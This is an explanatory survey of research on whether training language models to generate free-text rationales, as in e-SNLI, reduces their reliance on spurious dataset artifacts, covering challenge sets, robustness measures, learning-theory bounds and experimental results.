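# Does training language models to explain their labels make them more robust to spurious correlations?

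## Models that explain their labels, and the shortcuts they may learn

Fine-tuning means training an already trained language model further on examples of a particular task. When the task is classification, each example is usually a text and a label, and the model learns to output the label. In some datasets, each example also includes a sentence or two in which a person explains why the label is right. A model fine-tuned on such a dataset can learn to output an explanation along with the label. Researchers call this self-rationalisation and the explanation a rationale.

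Much of the interest in models that explain their labels comes from people who want to read why a model gave its answer. Models often pick up spurious correlations, which are statistical links between a label and a feature of the text that is no reason for that label. A model that exploits such a link has learned a shortcut, which works only while the link holds. Human rationales state actual reasons, so there is also hope that training on them might steer a model away from shortcuts. Ross, Peters and Marasović (2022), in *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested this directly and found effects that vary with the amount of training data and with the model.

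### Natural language inference and e-SNLI

Much of the evidence comes from one task, natural language inference (NLI). Each input is a pair of sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. The correct label is "entailment" if the premise implies the hypothesis, "contradiction" if the premise rules it out, and "neutral" if the premise leaves it open. The Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI) holds about 570,000 such pairs. Its premises are photo captions. Crowd workers wrote three hypotheses for each caption they received, one for each label. A later corpus, MultiNLI (MNLI), used the same procedure with premises from many genres.

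For *e-SNLI*, Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) paid crowd workers to explain the SNLI labels. In one item the premise is "An adult dressed in black holds a stick", the hypothesis is "An adult is walking away, empty-handed", and the label is contradiction. The explanation is "Holds a stick implies using hands so it is not empty-handed."

The workers knew the label before they wrote. They first highlighted the words they considered essential to it, then wrote an explanation that had to reuse at least half of those words. Some fell back on templates, such as writing "just because" before the premise and "doesn't mean" before the hypothesis. The team searched for these templates, found them in 11% of the explanations, and sent those back for rewriting. In a hand-graded sample of 1,000 explanations, the final error rate was 9.6%. It was about twice that for entailment, where workers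 often justified only part of the hypothesis.

The two steps of the procedure correspond to two kinds of rationale. A highlight is a set of words marked in the input. For the item above, it might be "holds a stick" and "empty-handed". These are the right words, but they don't explain that holding something takes a hand. A free-text rationale can state that link. Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020), in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, argue that highlights suit tasks where part of the input is enough to determine the answer, but that they necessarily fall short on inference and commonsense questions. From here on, "rationale" alone means a free-text rationale.

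### Label first, rationale first, or two models

Experimenters compare every self-rationalising model with a label-only model, which is the same pretrained model fine-tuned on the same examples to output only the label. There are three common ways to add the rationale, shown here on the item with the stick.

| Design | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Label-only (baseline) | premise and hypothesis | contradiction |
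| Label-first | premise and hypothesis | contradiction, then "Holds a stick implies using hands…" |
| Rationale-first | premise and hypothesis | "Holds a stick implies using hands…", then contradiction |
| Pipeline, first model | premise and hypothesis | "Holds a stick implies using hands…" |
| Pipeline, second model | the rationale alone | contradiction |

The order matters because a language model generates text one token at a time, and each token depends on the input and the tokens already generated. A label-first model produces its label before the explanation, so the explanation can't affect that label. If label-first training helps, it must do so by adjusting the parameters that both outputs share. In a rationale-first model, the label can depend on the rationale, but the model still has access to the premise and hypothesis, including any shortcut they contain. Only the pipeline removes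 the premise and hypothesis from the input to its last step.

The pipeline can lose accuracy because its second model receives only the rationale, which may not contain enough information to determine the label. As Camburu and colleagues point out, "A woman is a person" can justify entailment for one pair of sentences and contradiction for another. The problem is small on e-SNLI because the instructions asked for self-contained explanations, and a classifier given only the human explanation recovered the label 96.8% of the time. The problem is large on CoS-E, a set of commonsense questions with human rationales. Wiegreffe and colleagues fine-tuned T5, a pretrained model with 220 million parameters, and it answered 68.6% of the questions correctly from human rationales and answer choices, compared with 80.8% when it also received the question. Errors in the first model's rationales can also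 lower the second model's accuracy. On e-SNLI, their second model scored 97.7% with human rationales and 89.1% with rationales written by the first model.

The original e-SNLI experiments used recurrent networks, an older kind of model than today's language models. The label-first design was as accurate on SNLI as the label-only one (84.0%), while the better of two pipelines reached 81.7%. But when explanations for the first 100 test items were graded by hand, 64% of that pipeline's were correct, compared with 35% of label-first's among the items it had labelled correctly.

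Camburu and colleagues use "ExplainThenPredict" for a pipeline of two networks, but other researchers have used "explain-then-predict" for single models. Ross and colleagues use only models that give the label before the explanation, because earlier work had found that this order performed better in fine-tuning. They also train their self-rationalising models on every example twice, once with the rationale and once without, because training only with rationales did worse in their first trials. These models therefore differ from the label-only model in slightly more than the presence of an explanation.

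### Artifacts, and classifiers that never receive the premise

An artifact is a spurious correlation that enters a dataset through the way people built it. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) traces the artifacts in SNLI to the habits of crowd workers who had to write hypotheses quickly. A worker can write a contradiction by negating part of the photo caption or saying that the people in it are asleep, an entailment by replacing "dog" with "animal", and a neutral hypothesis by adding a purpose that the caption doesn't mention. The instructions may have encouraged these habits. Their sample premise, about two dogs running through a field, came with an entailed hypothesis about "animals outdoors", and both words turned out to be strong signs of entailment.

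Some of the resulting cues are extreme. The phrase "nobody is" occurs 1,784 times in the SNLI training data, always with the label "contradiction", according to *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (Román Jaimes, 2025). These labels may all be correct. For example, "Nobody is in a pool" contradicts a caption about a boy in a pool. But the same sentence follows from a caption about an empty pool, and a model that has learned to answer "contradiction" whenever it sees "nobody" gets that case wrong.

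To measure how well such cues predict the label, researchers train a classifier on the hypotheses alone. Without the premise, it should do little better than guessing, which yields about 33% with three balanced labels. Gururangan and colleagues used a simple classifier that treats a text as a bag of words and word pairs. It reached 67.0% on SNLI, where always choosing the most frequent label gives 34.3%, and about 53% on MNLI. Later figures for SNLI are also well above chance, though they differ with the model and the amount of training data. Proebsting and Poliak (2024), in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, report 72% for BERT, a widely used pretrained model. Román Jaimes reports 61.6% for the smaller ELECTRA-Small, which scores 89.4% when it also gets the premise. Mathew (2026), in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts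 in Natural Language Inference*, gives 57.7% against 33.3% for guessing, but its results table lists 45.8% for the hypothesis-only model, and the text does not explain the difference.

Language models, like hurried crowd workers, can introduce shortcuts into the data they write. Proebsting and Poliak gave three language models the original SNLI instructions, then trained classifiers to predict the labels from the generated hypotheses alone. The classifiers reached 86% to 96% accuracy. More than 10,000 of the contradictions GPT-4 wrote had people "swimming in a pool".

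Explanations are harder to produce from such cues than labels are. Camburu and colleagues trained a network to write the explanation from the hypothesis alone, and about 7 of its first 100 test explanations were correct. The same kind of network got 66 of the 100 labels right.

A hypothesis-only score proves that a shortcut is available, but not that a model given both sentences uses it. Gururangan and colleagues tested this by splitting the SNLI test set into items that their hypothesis-only classifier got right ("easy") and items that it got wrong ("hard"). The best of three models given both sentences scored 93.4% on the easy items and 72.7% on the hard ones. We would expect this gap if the models rely on artifacts, though some of the hard items are probably just difficult. Later studies also build hard subsets in other ways, always from items where the artifacts of the training data point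 to the wrong label.

### Two challenge sets: HANS and CAD

A hard subset still comes from the original test data. Challenge sets are new data, written so that a known shortcut gives wrong answers.

*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduces HANS, which targets three syntactic heuristics, each a special case of the one before. The broadest, word overlap, is to assume that a premise entails any hypothesis made up of its own words, but "The doctors visited the lawyer" does not entail "The lawyer visited the doctors". The second is to assume that a premise entails any unbroken sequence of its words, but "The senator near the lawyer danced" does not entail "The lawyer danced". The narrowest is to assume that a premise entails any complete grammatical unit within it, but "If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist" does not entail "The actor slept".

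HANS contains 10,000 pairs per heuristic, generated from templates, and the heuristic gives the right answer on half of them. It has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, so a prediction of "neutral" or "contradiction" counts as non-entailment, and chance is 50%. Four models trained on MNLI were nearly perfect on pairs where the heuristics were right but mostly scored below 10% where the heuristics were wrong.

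The training data explain much of this. In MNLI, when the premise contains every word of the hypothesis, 2,158 pairs are labeled entailment and 261 are not. SNLI is skewed the same way. Gururangan and colleagues found full overlap in 8.8% of its entailment pairs and 0.2% of the others.

HANS scores also vary widely between training runs. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times, varying only the order of the examples and the starting weights of the final classifier. Accuracy on ordinary MNLI data stayed between 83.6% and 84.8%, but on pairs like the one about the doctors and the lawyer it ranged from 0% to 66%. Comparing one self-rationalising run with one label-only run on such pairs therefore provides very little evidence about the effect of explanations. Ross and colleagues average over five runs for NLI, which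 is better, but five is still a small number given this much variation.

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) introduced counterfactually-augmented data (CAD) in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*. They asked crowd workers to change SNLI items only as much as needed to make a different label correct. Given the premise "Students are inside of a lecture hall", a worker changed the entailed hypothesis "Students are indoors" to the contradictory "Students are on the soccer field". In other edits, workers changed the premise and kept the hypothesis the same.

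Models that rely on shortcuts do especially badly on the edited premises. The hypothesis stays word for word the same while the label changes, so any cue in the hypothesis that pointed to the original label now points to a wrong one. A hypothesis-only network fell from 69.0% on original SNLI items to 15.4% on these, far below chance. BERT, trained on full pairs, fell from 90.4% to 54.3%, but it scored 74.3% on edited hypotheses, so a single CAD score averages over two rather different tests.

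HANS and CAD have opposite weaknesses. A failure on HANS points to a specific heuristic, but the sentences are artificial and cover only one family of cues. CAD reads like ordinary SNLI, but a model can fail an item there for reasons unrelated to artifacts.

### What "more robust" can mean

Studies of self-rationalisation ask whether it makes a model more robust, and they measure at least three different things under that word.

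One measure of robustness is a model's accuracy on ordinary data minus its accuracy on data where the spurious cue no longer helps. Ross and colleagues report a measure of this kind, the gap in accuracy between easy and hard subsets.

Another measure is how strongly the predictions depend on the cue, whether or not they are correct. Experimenters who plant a cue in the training data can compute the correlation between its presence and the predicted label. For natural artifacts, Mathew counts how often a full model gives the same label as a hypothesis-only model. Even a perfect model would agree with the hypothesis-only model on every item that the latter gets right, so the target for this count should not be zero.

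The remaining one is plain accuracy on the shifted data, such as the score on HANS or CAD.

These can disagree, as in an invented example where a task has two equally frequent labels, yes and no. In the training data, a cue appears in every yes example and in none of the no examples. The label-only model is correct 100% of the time when the cue points to the right label and 60% of the time when it points to the wrong one. For the self-rationalising model, the figures are 80% and 56%. The cue always points to the right label in the ordinary test set, but only half the time in the shifted set.

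| | Label-only | Self-rationalising |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, ordinary test set | 100% | 80% |
| Accuracy, shifted test set | 80% | 68% |
| Loss of accuracy | 20 points | 12 points |
| Correlation of prediction with cue, shifted set | 0.40 | 0.24 |

The self-rationalising model's performance drops less and it depends less on the cue, but it performs worse on both test sets, even on the items where the cue is misleading.

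Something similar happens with real data. Kaushik and colleagues trained BERT on 8,300 original SNLI pairs, and its accuracy fell from 77.8% on ordinary items to 55.4% on edited ones, a loss of 22 points. With 500,000 pairs, it fell from 90.4% to 64.3%, a loss of 26 points. Measured by the drop in accuracy, the model trained on less data is more robust, although it gets fewer of the edited items right. A model that guessed at random would lose no accuracy and depend on no cue. Accuracy on shifted data has the opposite problem, because it can rise when a model gets better at the task in general but relies on the shortcut as much as before.

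## Why writing explanations could help, and why it might not

A model can predict a label correctly from any feature that correlates with it, but to explain the label it has to state the particular reason. The model therefore has to learn more when it is trained on explanations than when it is trained on labels alone. Whether the extra learning affects the label depends partly on whether the model writes the explanation or the label first.

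### What the order of the output implies

Let x be the input, y the label and r the rationale. A self-rationalising model assigns a probability to every combination of y and r, and the output order determines how it splits that probability into factors:

Label-first: p(y, r | x) = p(y | x) · p(r | x, y)

Rationale-first: p(y, r | x) = p(r | x) · p(y | x, r)

Both equations hold for any probability distribution. The difference is in which factors the network learns to compute.

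Training minimises a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct output. For a label-first model, the loss is −ln p(y | x) − ln p(r | x, y), and the first term is exactly the loss of a label-only model. If two separate networks computed the two terms, adding the second would leave the label predictor unchanged. In a single network, both terms adjust the same parameters, and training on the rationale can affect the label only through those shared parameters.

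If a model is trained to write the label before the explanation, a user can stop it as soon as it has written the label. *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation* (2024) makes this point about distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. In its experiments, small models did better when the explanation came after the label in the training data than when it came before. Those models wrote the label first, so any benefit from the explanations came from training on them.

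In a rationale-first model, a bad rationale can cause a wrong label. Suppose a model writes a good rationale for 90% of inputs, and gets the label right 98% of the time after a good rationale but only 40% after a bad one. Its accuracy is 0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.4, or 92.2%. A label-only model with 95% accuracy would be more accurate overall.

Small errors also add up over the length of a rationale. *Stochastic Autoregressive Learning* (2026) proves this for sequences built from two possible tokens, using KL divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. The error over a sequence of M tokens is the sum of the per-token errors, so keeping the total below ε requires an average error per token below ε/M. Label-first models avoid this problem. *Boosting LLM Translation Skills without General Ability Loss via Rationale Distillation* (2024) cites earlier work suggesting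 that placing the rationale after the answer makes training less sensitive to faulty rationales.

Training a model to write its rationale before its label also means that a shortcut can influence the rationale. On e-SNLI, a human explanation alone is nearly always enough to determine the label, so the step from rationale to label is easy. But the model still has to write the rationale from the input. It could see the word "nobody", write an explanation of why the sentences contradict each other, and then correctly infer "contradiction" from that explanation.

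### A toy case

An invented task illustrates the argument that explanations help. Each input is a caption that names one animal, and the label is "mammal" or "bird". The mammals are dogs, cats, horses and cows, the birds are hens, ducks, geese and owls, and all eight are equally common. By accident, every mammal caption in the training data ends with a full stop and no bird caption does. The rationales have the form "A dog is a mammal."

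One model predicts the label from the full stop and another predicts it from the animal. Both give probability 1 to every correct label, so both have a label loss of −ln 1 = 0. More training data from the same source would not distinguish between them.

A model that uses only the full stop can predict that the animal is a mammal, but not which mammal. When it has to name the animal in the rationale, the best it can do is give "dog", "cat", "horse" and "cow" a probability of 1/4 each. Its loss on that word is then ln 4, or about 1.39 nats (the unit of information when logarithms are natural), while a model that reads the animal has zero loss. Training on the rationales therefore keeps pushing the network to represent the animal even when the label loss is already zero.

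In general, the penalty for relying on the cue is the uncertainty about the reason that remains once the cue is known. It is ln k when each class has k equally likely reasons, and zero when each class has only one. Explanations that are nearly the same for every example of a class therefore provide little pressure against a shortcut. For example, if 97% of the mammals were dogs and the other three kinds made up 1% each, the penalty on mammal captions would be only about 0.17 nats.

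### The gap in the argument

A network that represents the animal doesn't have to use that representation to predict the label. It can copy "dog" from the caption into the rationale and still use the full stop to predict both the label and the word "mammal" in the rationale.

| What the network uses | Label loss | Loss on the animal's name | Labels correct if bird captions have the full stops instead |
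|---|---|---|---|
| Full stop for everything | 0 | 1.39 | 0% |
| Full stop for the label, animal for its name | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Animal for everything | 0 | 0 | 100% |

Training on rationales rules out the network in the first row, but the other two networks have the same loss. Writing the rationale first doesn't solve this, because the full stop is still in the input when the model writes "mammal".

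Real models can also produce explanations that are disconnected from the label. *Few Shot Rationale Generation using Self-Training with Dual Teachers* (2023) gives an e-SNLI example in which a model asked to explain a given label wrote the same explanation for "neutral" as for "contradiction". When training included a constraint that tied explanations to labels, the explanation matched the assigned label.

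Training a network to write rationales could help because it predicts the rationale and the label from the same layers, so features learned for the rationale could also be used for the label. How much this would help depends on why the network relies on the spurious feature. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026), a theoretical study, notes that many remedies rest on tenuous assumptions about this, such as the assumption that the network learns both the real and spurious features but gives them the wrong weights in its last layer. If that is true, rationales mostly teach the network something it already represents, and the wrong weights may remain. If the network instead learns only the spurious feature, rationales could supply the missing one. Even then, the label loss may already be close to zero, so it would do little to make the network use the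 new feature to predict the label.

### Regularisation, capacity and artifacts in the rationales

Explanations could also affect robustness in ways that have little to do with the reasons they give. Ross and colleagues consider the hypothesis that explanations act as regularisation, which means anything in training that keeps a model from fitting the peculiarities of its examples too closely. Producing extra text might do this regardless of its content. Experimenters can test this by shuffling the rationales among the examples. If the hypothesis is right, the shuffled rationales should help about as much as the correct ones.

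Regularisation might not protect against shortcuts, though. In the toy case, using the full stop to predict the label is a simple rule that works for every training example, so regularisation that favours simple rules could make the model more likely to adopt it.

The extra text might instead do harm, because learning to write fluent explanations uses some of the network's limited parameters and training. Rationales are also much longer than labels. In the commonsense questions that Ross and colleagues use, the shortest of three kinds of rationale averages 29 tokens. If every token counts equally, a one-token label followed by a rationale of that length contributes only one thirtieth of the terms in the loss.

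Ross and colleagues suspected a problem of this sort in their first trials, where models trained only with rationales may have overfitted to writing them. If limited capacity is the cause, the problem should be smaller in larger models and in models whose training gives the label more weight.

Rationales can also contain artifacts. The toy calculation depended on the cue not revealing the reason, but people who explain hundreds of labels develop habits, as the templates in e-SNLI showed. If a template goes with one label, a model can produce the template from the label alone. The e-SNLI rule that workers reuse the words they highlighted may have added another problem. An explanation of why "Nobody is in a pool" contradicts a caption is likely to contain "nobody", so training on it teaches the model to mention the word that serves as the shortcut.

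Such habits can account for only part of e-SNLI. Camburu and colleagues trained a network on hypotheses alone, and it rarely wrote a correct explanation, so most of the explanations contain information that cues in the hypothesis don't provide.

### Results from learning theory

Learning theorists have studied how many examples a learner needs (the sample complexity) when it receives explanations along with labels. Their results show precisely when explanations carry useful information, but they depend on assumptions that matter here.

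Pukdee, Sam and colleagues (2023), in *Learning with Explanation Constraints*, treat an explanation as a property of the classifier itself. An annotator might specify, for example, that the classifier's output shouldn't change when a certain feature changes. The learner then considers only classifiers that satisfy such constraints, at least approximately, on a sample of inputs. With high probability, the error of the classifier it picks is at most the sum of

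- the error of the best classifier that satisfies a slightly stricter version of the constraints,
- twice the Rademacher complexity of the remaining classifiers, which measures how well they could fit random labels, and
- a term that shrinks as the number of labelled examples grows.

Without explanations, the first two terms would refer to all classifiers. Constraints lower the second term by leaving fewer candidates, but they can raise the first if they exclude the best classifier. Good explanations therefore reduce the need for labelled data, but wrong ones can cause errors that more labelled data won't remove. Pukdee and colleagues analyse this for constraints on gradients, which measure how strongly the output responds to each input feature. For linear models with many input features, a constraint that keeps the classifier's weights within a small angle τ of the right direction shrinks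 the complexity term by a factor of roughly τ. They note that such constraints help mainly when labels are scarce.

The theorem doesn't apply directly to self-rationalisation. A gradient constraint restricts what the label depends on, but a free-text rationale is a second output, and the model can predict the label without using anything the rationale mentions. In the toy case, Pukdee and colleagues define explanations in a way that assumes this gap doesn't exist. Their bound also covers only new inputs from the same distribution as the training data, where the spurious correlation still holds.

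*CoT Information* (Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty, 2025) studies a setting closer to self-rationalisation. "CoT" stands for chain of thought, the intermediate steps that lead to an answer. In the paper's framework, each candidate function takes an input and returns a label and a chain of thought. The learner picks any candidate that reproduces every label and chain in the training data, but is tested only on the labels.

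Their central quantity measures how quickly training data expose a bad candidate. Take every candidate whose label is wrong on more than a fraction ε of inputs, and find the one that most often agrees with the correct function on both the label and the chain. The CoT information I(ε) is the negative logarithm of how often it agrees. For a finite set H of candidates and a permitted failure probability δ, the number of examples that suffices is

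m = (ln |H| + ln(1/δ)) / I(ε)

Training on labels alone gives the same formula with ε in place of I(ε). Suppose the bad candidate that is hardest to detect gets 1% of labels wrong, but gets either the label or the chain wrong on half of the inputs. Then I(ε) is −ln 0.5, or about 0.69, compared with 0.01 for labels alone, so the learner needs about 69 times fewer examples with chains.

Under these assumptions, I(ε) is never smaller than ε, so chains of thought can't hurt. They also don't help if any way of producing chains can be combined with any way of producing labels, because the chain then carries no information about the label.

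The guarantee requires some candidate to reproduce every label and every chain exactly. That is unrealistic for human explanations, since two people rarely explain the same label in the same words. Altabaa and colleagues show that chains can do harm when this assumption fails. In their example, some candidate gets every label right, but none ever reproduces a chain. A learner that counts an example as correct only if both its label and its chain match cannot tell the candidates apart, although a learner that ignored the chains could find the right one.

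An appendix extends the result to a test distribution that differs from the training distribution. The formula stays the same, but I(ε) now covers candidates that get more than a fraction ε of labels wrong on the test distribution, and measures how often they agree with the correct function on the training distribution.

In the toy case, with the full stops swapped in the test captions, the formula gives the same numbers as before. A candidate that uses only the full stop gets every training label right, so labels alone provide no information against it. If its rationale always names a dog for mammals and a hen for birds, it matches the correct rationale a quarter of the time, so the information is ln 4. But a candidate that copies the animal's name into its rationale and takes the label from the full stop matches every label and rationale in training. If the candidates include it, the information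 is zero and the formula gives no finite number of examples.

So the theory covers distribution shift, but it gives no guarantee unless something rules out the copying candidate. Altabaa and colleagues give an example where this works, a machine that reads a string and changes state with each symbol. The chain lists the states, and the label indicates whether the string belongs to the machine's language. Under certain conditions, chains for strings of one length reveal all the machine's rules for changing state, so the learner can label strings of any length. In this example the label follows from the states in the chain, but nothing guarantees a comparable connection between label and explanation when a network writes free-text explanations.

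*Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) shows that a learner that sees only final answers often needs more examples when the reasoning is longer, but that length doesn't affect the number needed when the learner also sees the steps. *A Theory of Online Learning with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) derives another bound that doesn't depend on length, and *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Learning Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* (2026) studies learners that must get every step right. All three papers assume that a single rule produces each step, including the answer, from what came before. Their sample-complexity bounds also assume that test inputs come from the training distribution, so they don't address what happens when a cue stops predicting the label.

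### A demonstration in simulated agents

Experiments are needed to show whether a network uses what it learned for its explanations when it makes decisions. Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*, using reinforcement-learning agents, which learn by trial and reward, rather than language models. Each agent moved around a simulated two-dimensional room with four objects and received a reward for touching the odd one out.

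In training, one object differed from the other three in colour, shape and texture, so any one of these features was enough to find it. In the test, one object had a unique colour, another a unique shape and a third a unique texture, while the fourth had no unique feature. The agent's choice showed which feature it had learned to use.

Some agents learned only from rewards. Others also learned to predict explanations, which described an object when the agent stood next to it and gave the reason a choice was right or wrong. Each of these agents was trained on explanations that mentioned only one feature, such as texture. The rewards were the same in all conditions, and the agents received no explanations during the test.

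Without explanations, agents chose the object with the unique colour 55.4% of the time, the unique shape 24.2% and the unique texture 15.4%. Agents that had learned to explain colour chose by colour 95.5% of the time. Those trained to explain shape chose by shape 87.5% of the time, and those trained to explain texture chose by texture 86.2% of the time. Each condition had only three training runs, but these differences are far larger than the variation between runs.

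The result is directly relevant to label-first models. A separate part of the network produced the explanations, so they could influence the agent's choice only through the layers both outputs shared. An agent could have learned to describe texture and still chosen by colour without losing any reward, but this mostly didn't happen.

Regularisation is unlikely to be why explanations helped, because explaining different features led to different choices. In related odd-one-out tasks, Lampinen and colleagues also tried random explanations unrelated to the objects in the room and found no benefit. Agents also did not benefit from receiving explanations as input instead of predicting them.

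A later study, *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023), reports that agents that learn passively, from recorded data alone, can sometimes generalise correctly despite confounded features, particularly with the help of explanations. Fine-tuning on a fixed dataset is also passive learning.

Still, Lampinen and colleagues tested explanations under favourable conditions. A program wrote the explanations from templates, so they were always correct. They always named the feature that the experimenters wanted the agent to use, and no other feature that could serve as a shortcut. Explanations of a choice also stated the rule, for example that an object was correct because it was "uniquely horizontal-striped". Such a rule is harder to produce by copying than the name of an animal in a caption. Lampinen and colleagues also gave the explanation loss a weight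 of about 0.03, which kept it from dominating training.

Timing may also have helped. In the basic version of the task, agents learned to predict explanations well before they learned to choose the right object, so they probably already had the relevant features when they needed them. In fine-tuning on NLI, the order may be reversed, because learning a cue like "nobody" is easier than learning to write a correct explanation. The e-SNLI annotators were also justifying labels they had been given, and nobody had told them which shortcuts a model might take.

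## Tests on artifacts that occur in real datasets

Ross and colleagues trained more than 700 models on two tasks to test whether human explanations make models rely less on artifacts. Explanations tended to help when training data were scarce and often hurt when data were plentiful. But many of the individual differences are small compared with the noise, and one of the two datasets may contain hardly any artifacts.

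### Six models, two tasks

Ross and colleagues fine-tuned six pretrained models with 140 to 774 million parameters: the base and large versions of T5 and BART, and the medium and large versions of GPT-2. T5 and BART encode the input with one component and generate the output with another, while GPT-2 processes both as a single sequence. The standard release of T5 had already been trained on NLI data, which would have confounded comparisons between small and large training sets, so they used a version without that training.

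The first task was NLI, with the e-SNLI explanations. The second was CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions that Talmor, Herzig and colleagues introduced in *CommonsenseQA* (2018). One question is where you would get a dog, with the options a pet store, outside, a neighbor's house, a park and a rug. The rationales come from the companion dataset ECQA and explain why the right answer is correct.

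Ross and colleagues trained models on 1,000, 2,500, 5,000, 10,000, 50,000 or 100,000 examples for NLI, and on 1,000, 5,000 or all 7,598 for CommonsenseQA. In each setting, they compared a label-only model with a label-first one, using five random seeds for NLI and ten for CommonsenseQA, for a total of 360 models per task. They chose the final version of each model by its ordinary label accuracy, so the selection didn't favour robust models.

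The label-first models were trained on each example, including its label, twice per pass over the data, so they received twice as many updates as the label-only models. Ross and colleagues don't describe a label-only model trained on duplicated examples, which would have been the cleanest control. But the doubling alone probably doesn't explain the gains, because models trained the same way on shuffled rationales mostly did worse than the label-only models.

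There were five measures of robustness for NLI: accuracy on HANS, accuracy on CAD, accuracy on the SNLI test items that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong, accuracy on a new hard subset, and the gap in accuracy between that subset and a new easy one. CommonsenseQA has no challenge sets like HANS and CAD, so only the last two measures were available for it.

### Which words count as artifacts

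To list artifacts for the new subsets, Ross and colleagues used a test from *Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021). Gardner and colleagues argue that in a test of language understanding, no single word should carry any information about the label, and they count any such correlation as spurious. For example, a film review that contains "amazing" is probably positive, but a competent reader wouldn't decide on that word alone, because the review might be sarcastic or the word might follow a "not". By this standard, each word in SNLI, which has three balanced labels, should occur with each label a third of the time.

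The z-statistic measures how far a word departs from this:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n)

Here n is the number of times the word occurs, p̂ is the share of those occurrences that come with a given label, and p₀ is the expected share. Suppose a word occurs in 400 items, and 200 of them are contradictions. Then p̂ is 0.5, p₀ is 1/3, and the denominator is √(0.2222 / 400), or about 0.0236. Dividing the difference of 0.1667 by 0.0236 gives a z of about 7.1, which is far too large to attribute to chance. If the word occurred only 12 times, 6 of them in contradictions, z would be about 1.2, and the skew could easily be due to chance.

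Because z grows with the square root of n, larger datasets have more detectable artifacts. Gardner and colleagues model this for a task with two labels. If annotators discard a fraction r of the examples in which a word comes with one label, the other label's expected share of the word's remaining examples is 1/(2 − r) instead of one half. For r = 0.1, this share is 52.6% regardless of dataset size, which gives a z of about 1.1 for a word that occurs 400 times and 10.5 for one that occurs 40,000 times.

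Slight biases in common words can still affect models. Gardner and colleagues tested an SNLI-trained classifier on single-word inputs. It gave each label a higher average probability on the 50 words with the highest z for that label than on the 50 with the lowest. The difference was 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that single-word inputs are very unnatural, so the result may not reflect how the classifier treats the same words in a sentence.

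Ross and colleagues listed 3,496 artifacts in SNLI. The strongest is word overlap (z = 140). When at least 80% of the hypothesis's words are also in the premise, the label tends to be entailment. The second strongest is the word "for" (z = 94), which points to neutral. "Nobody" is a much more reliable sign of contradiction, but it is rarer and has a z of only 68. The CommonsenseQA list has 43 artifacts, which are words that occur unusually often in the correct option. The strongest is "fountain" (z = 3.5).

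Ross and colleagues counted every feature with z above 2, except very rare and very frequent ones. Gardner and colleagues used a much stricter threshold, a z of about 5, which they got by dividing a significance level of 0.01 by the roughly 28,000 words they tested (a Bonferroni correction).

### Easy and hard items

An SNLI test item is hard if its artifacts point only to wrong labels, and easy if they point only to the right one. For example, a pair labeled "entailment" whose only artifact is "sleeping" would be hard. Ross and colleagues left out items whose artifacts point both ways. In CommonsenseQA, a question is hard if an artifact such as "fountain" occurs in a wrong option, and easy if it occurs in the correct one.

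This leaves 76 easy and 333 hard items from an NLI test set of roughly 10,000, and 82 easy and 372 hard items for CommonsenseQA. The NLI subsets are so small because words like "for", "to", "no" and "there" all count as artifacts, and most sentence pairs contain several that conflict. The remaining pairs are unusual and probably shorter than average.

The artifacts also come from the full SNLI training set of 549,339 pairs, while some of the models trained on only 1,000. The phrase "nobody is", for instance, would appear about three times in a sample that size. A model can learn from 1,000 examples that word overlap suggests entailment, but it can't have learned many of the rarer cues from them.

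*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) tests in two steps whether a classifier relies on a cue. The first step uses items that contain the cue but don't have the label it correlates with. In MNLI, for example, "never" correlates with contradiction, so the method selects pairs that contain "never" but are entailments or neutral. If the classifier answers "contradiction" significantly more often on these pairs than on items without the word, a language model then rewrites pairs to remove the cue while preserving the relation between the sentences. If this lowers the classifier's probability for the suspected label, the classifier was relying on the cue.

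By this test, BERT relied on nine of ten cues in MNLI, while RoBERTa, a related model, relied on six. A single list of artifacts for all models, like the one Ross and colleagues used, can't capture such differences. Ravuru and Srivastava tested label-only classifiers, but the same method could compare a label-only model with its self-rationalising counterpart.

### Results for natural language inference

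Ross and colleagues give exact figures for four of the six models at the smallest data size. Each cell shows the label-only model's score in percent, followed by the change with rationales and the standard error of that change. In the last row, a negative change is an improvement.

| 1,000 training examples | BART-base | BART-large | GPT-2 medium | T5-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test set | 75.4; +0.21 ± 0.18 | 84.6; +1.05 ± 0.21 | 66.4; +1.12 ± 0.66 | 84.0; +0.26 ± 0.21 |
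| CAD | 57.9; +1.04 ± 0.63 | 71.2; +1.75 ± 0.34 | 48.8; +0.80 ± 0.73 | 71.1; +0.62 ± 0.48 |
| HANS | 51.3; +0.96 ± 0.62 | 50.2; +0.44 ± 0.19 | 52.7; +1.42 ± 0.27 | 51.5; −1.13 ± 0.17 |
| Items a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong | 59.8; −0.18 ± 0.38 | 73.7; +1.56 ± 0.40 | 48.7; +0.59 ± 1.07 | 74.3; −0.10 ± 0.40 |
| New hard subset | 56.9; +1.41 ± 0.46 | 73.8; +2.04 ± 0.91 | 47.6; +3.61 ± 2.16 | 75.5; −0.42 ± 1.11 |
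| Gap between easy and hard | 25.4; −2.73 ± 1.65 | 14.7; −2.04 ± 1.93 | 33.4; −3.94 ± 3.97 | 10.5; +2.06 ± 2.33 |

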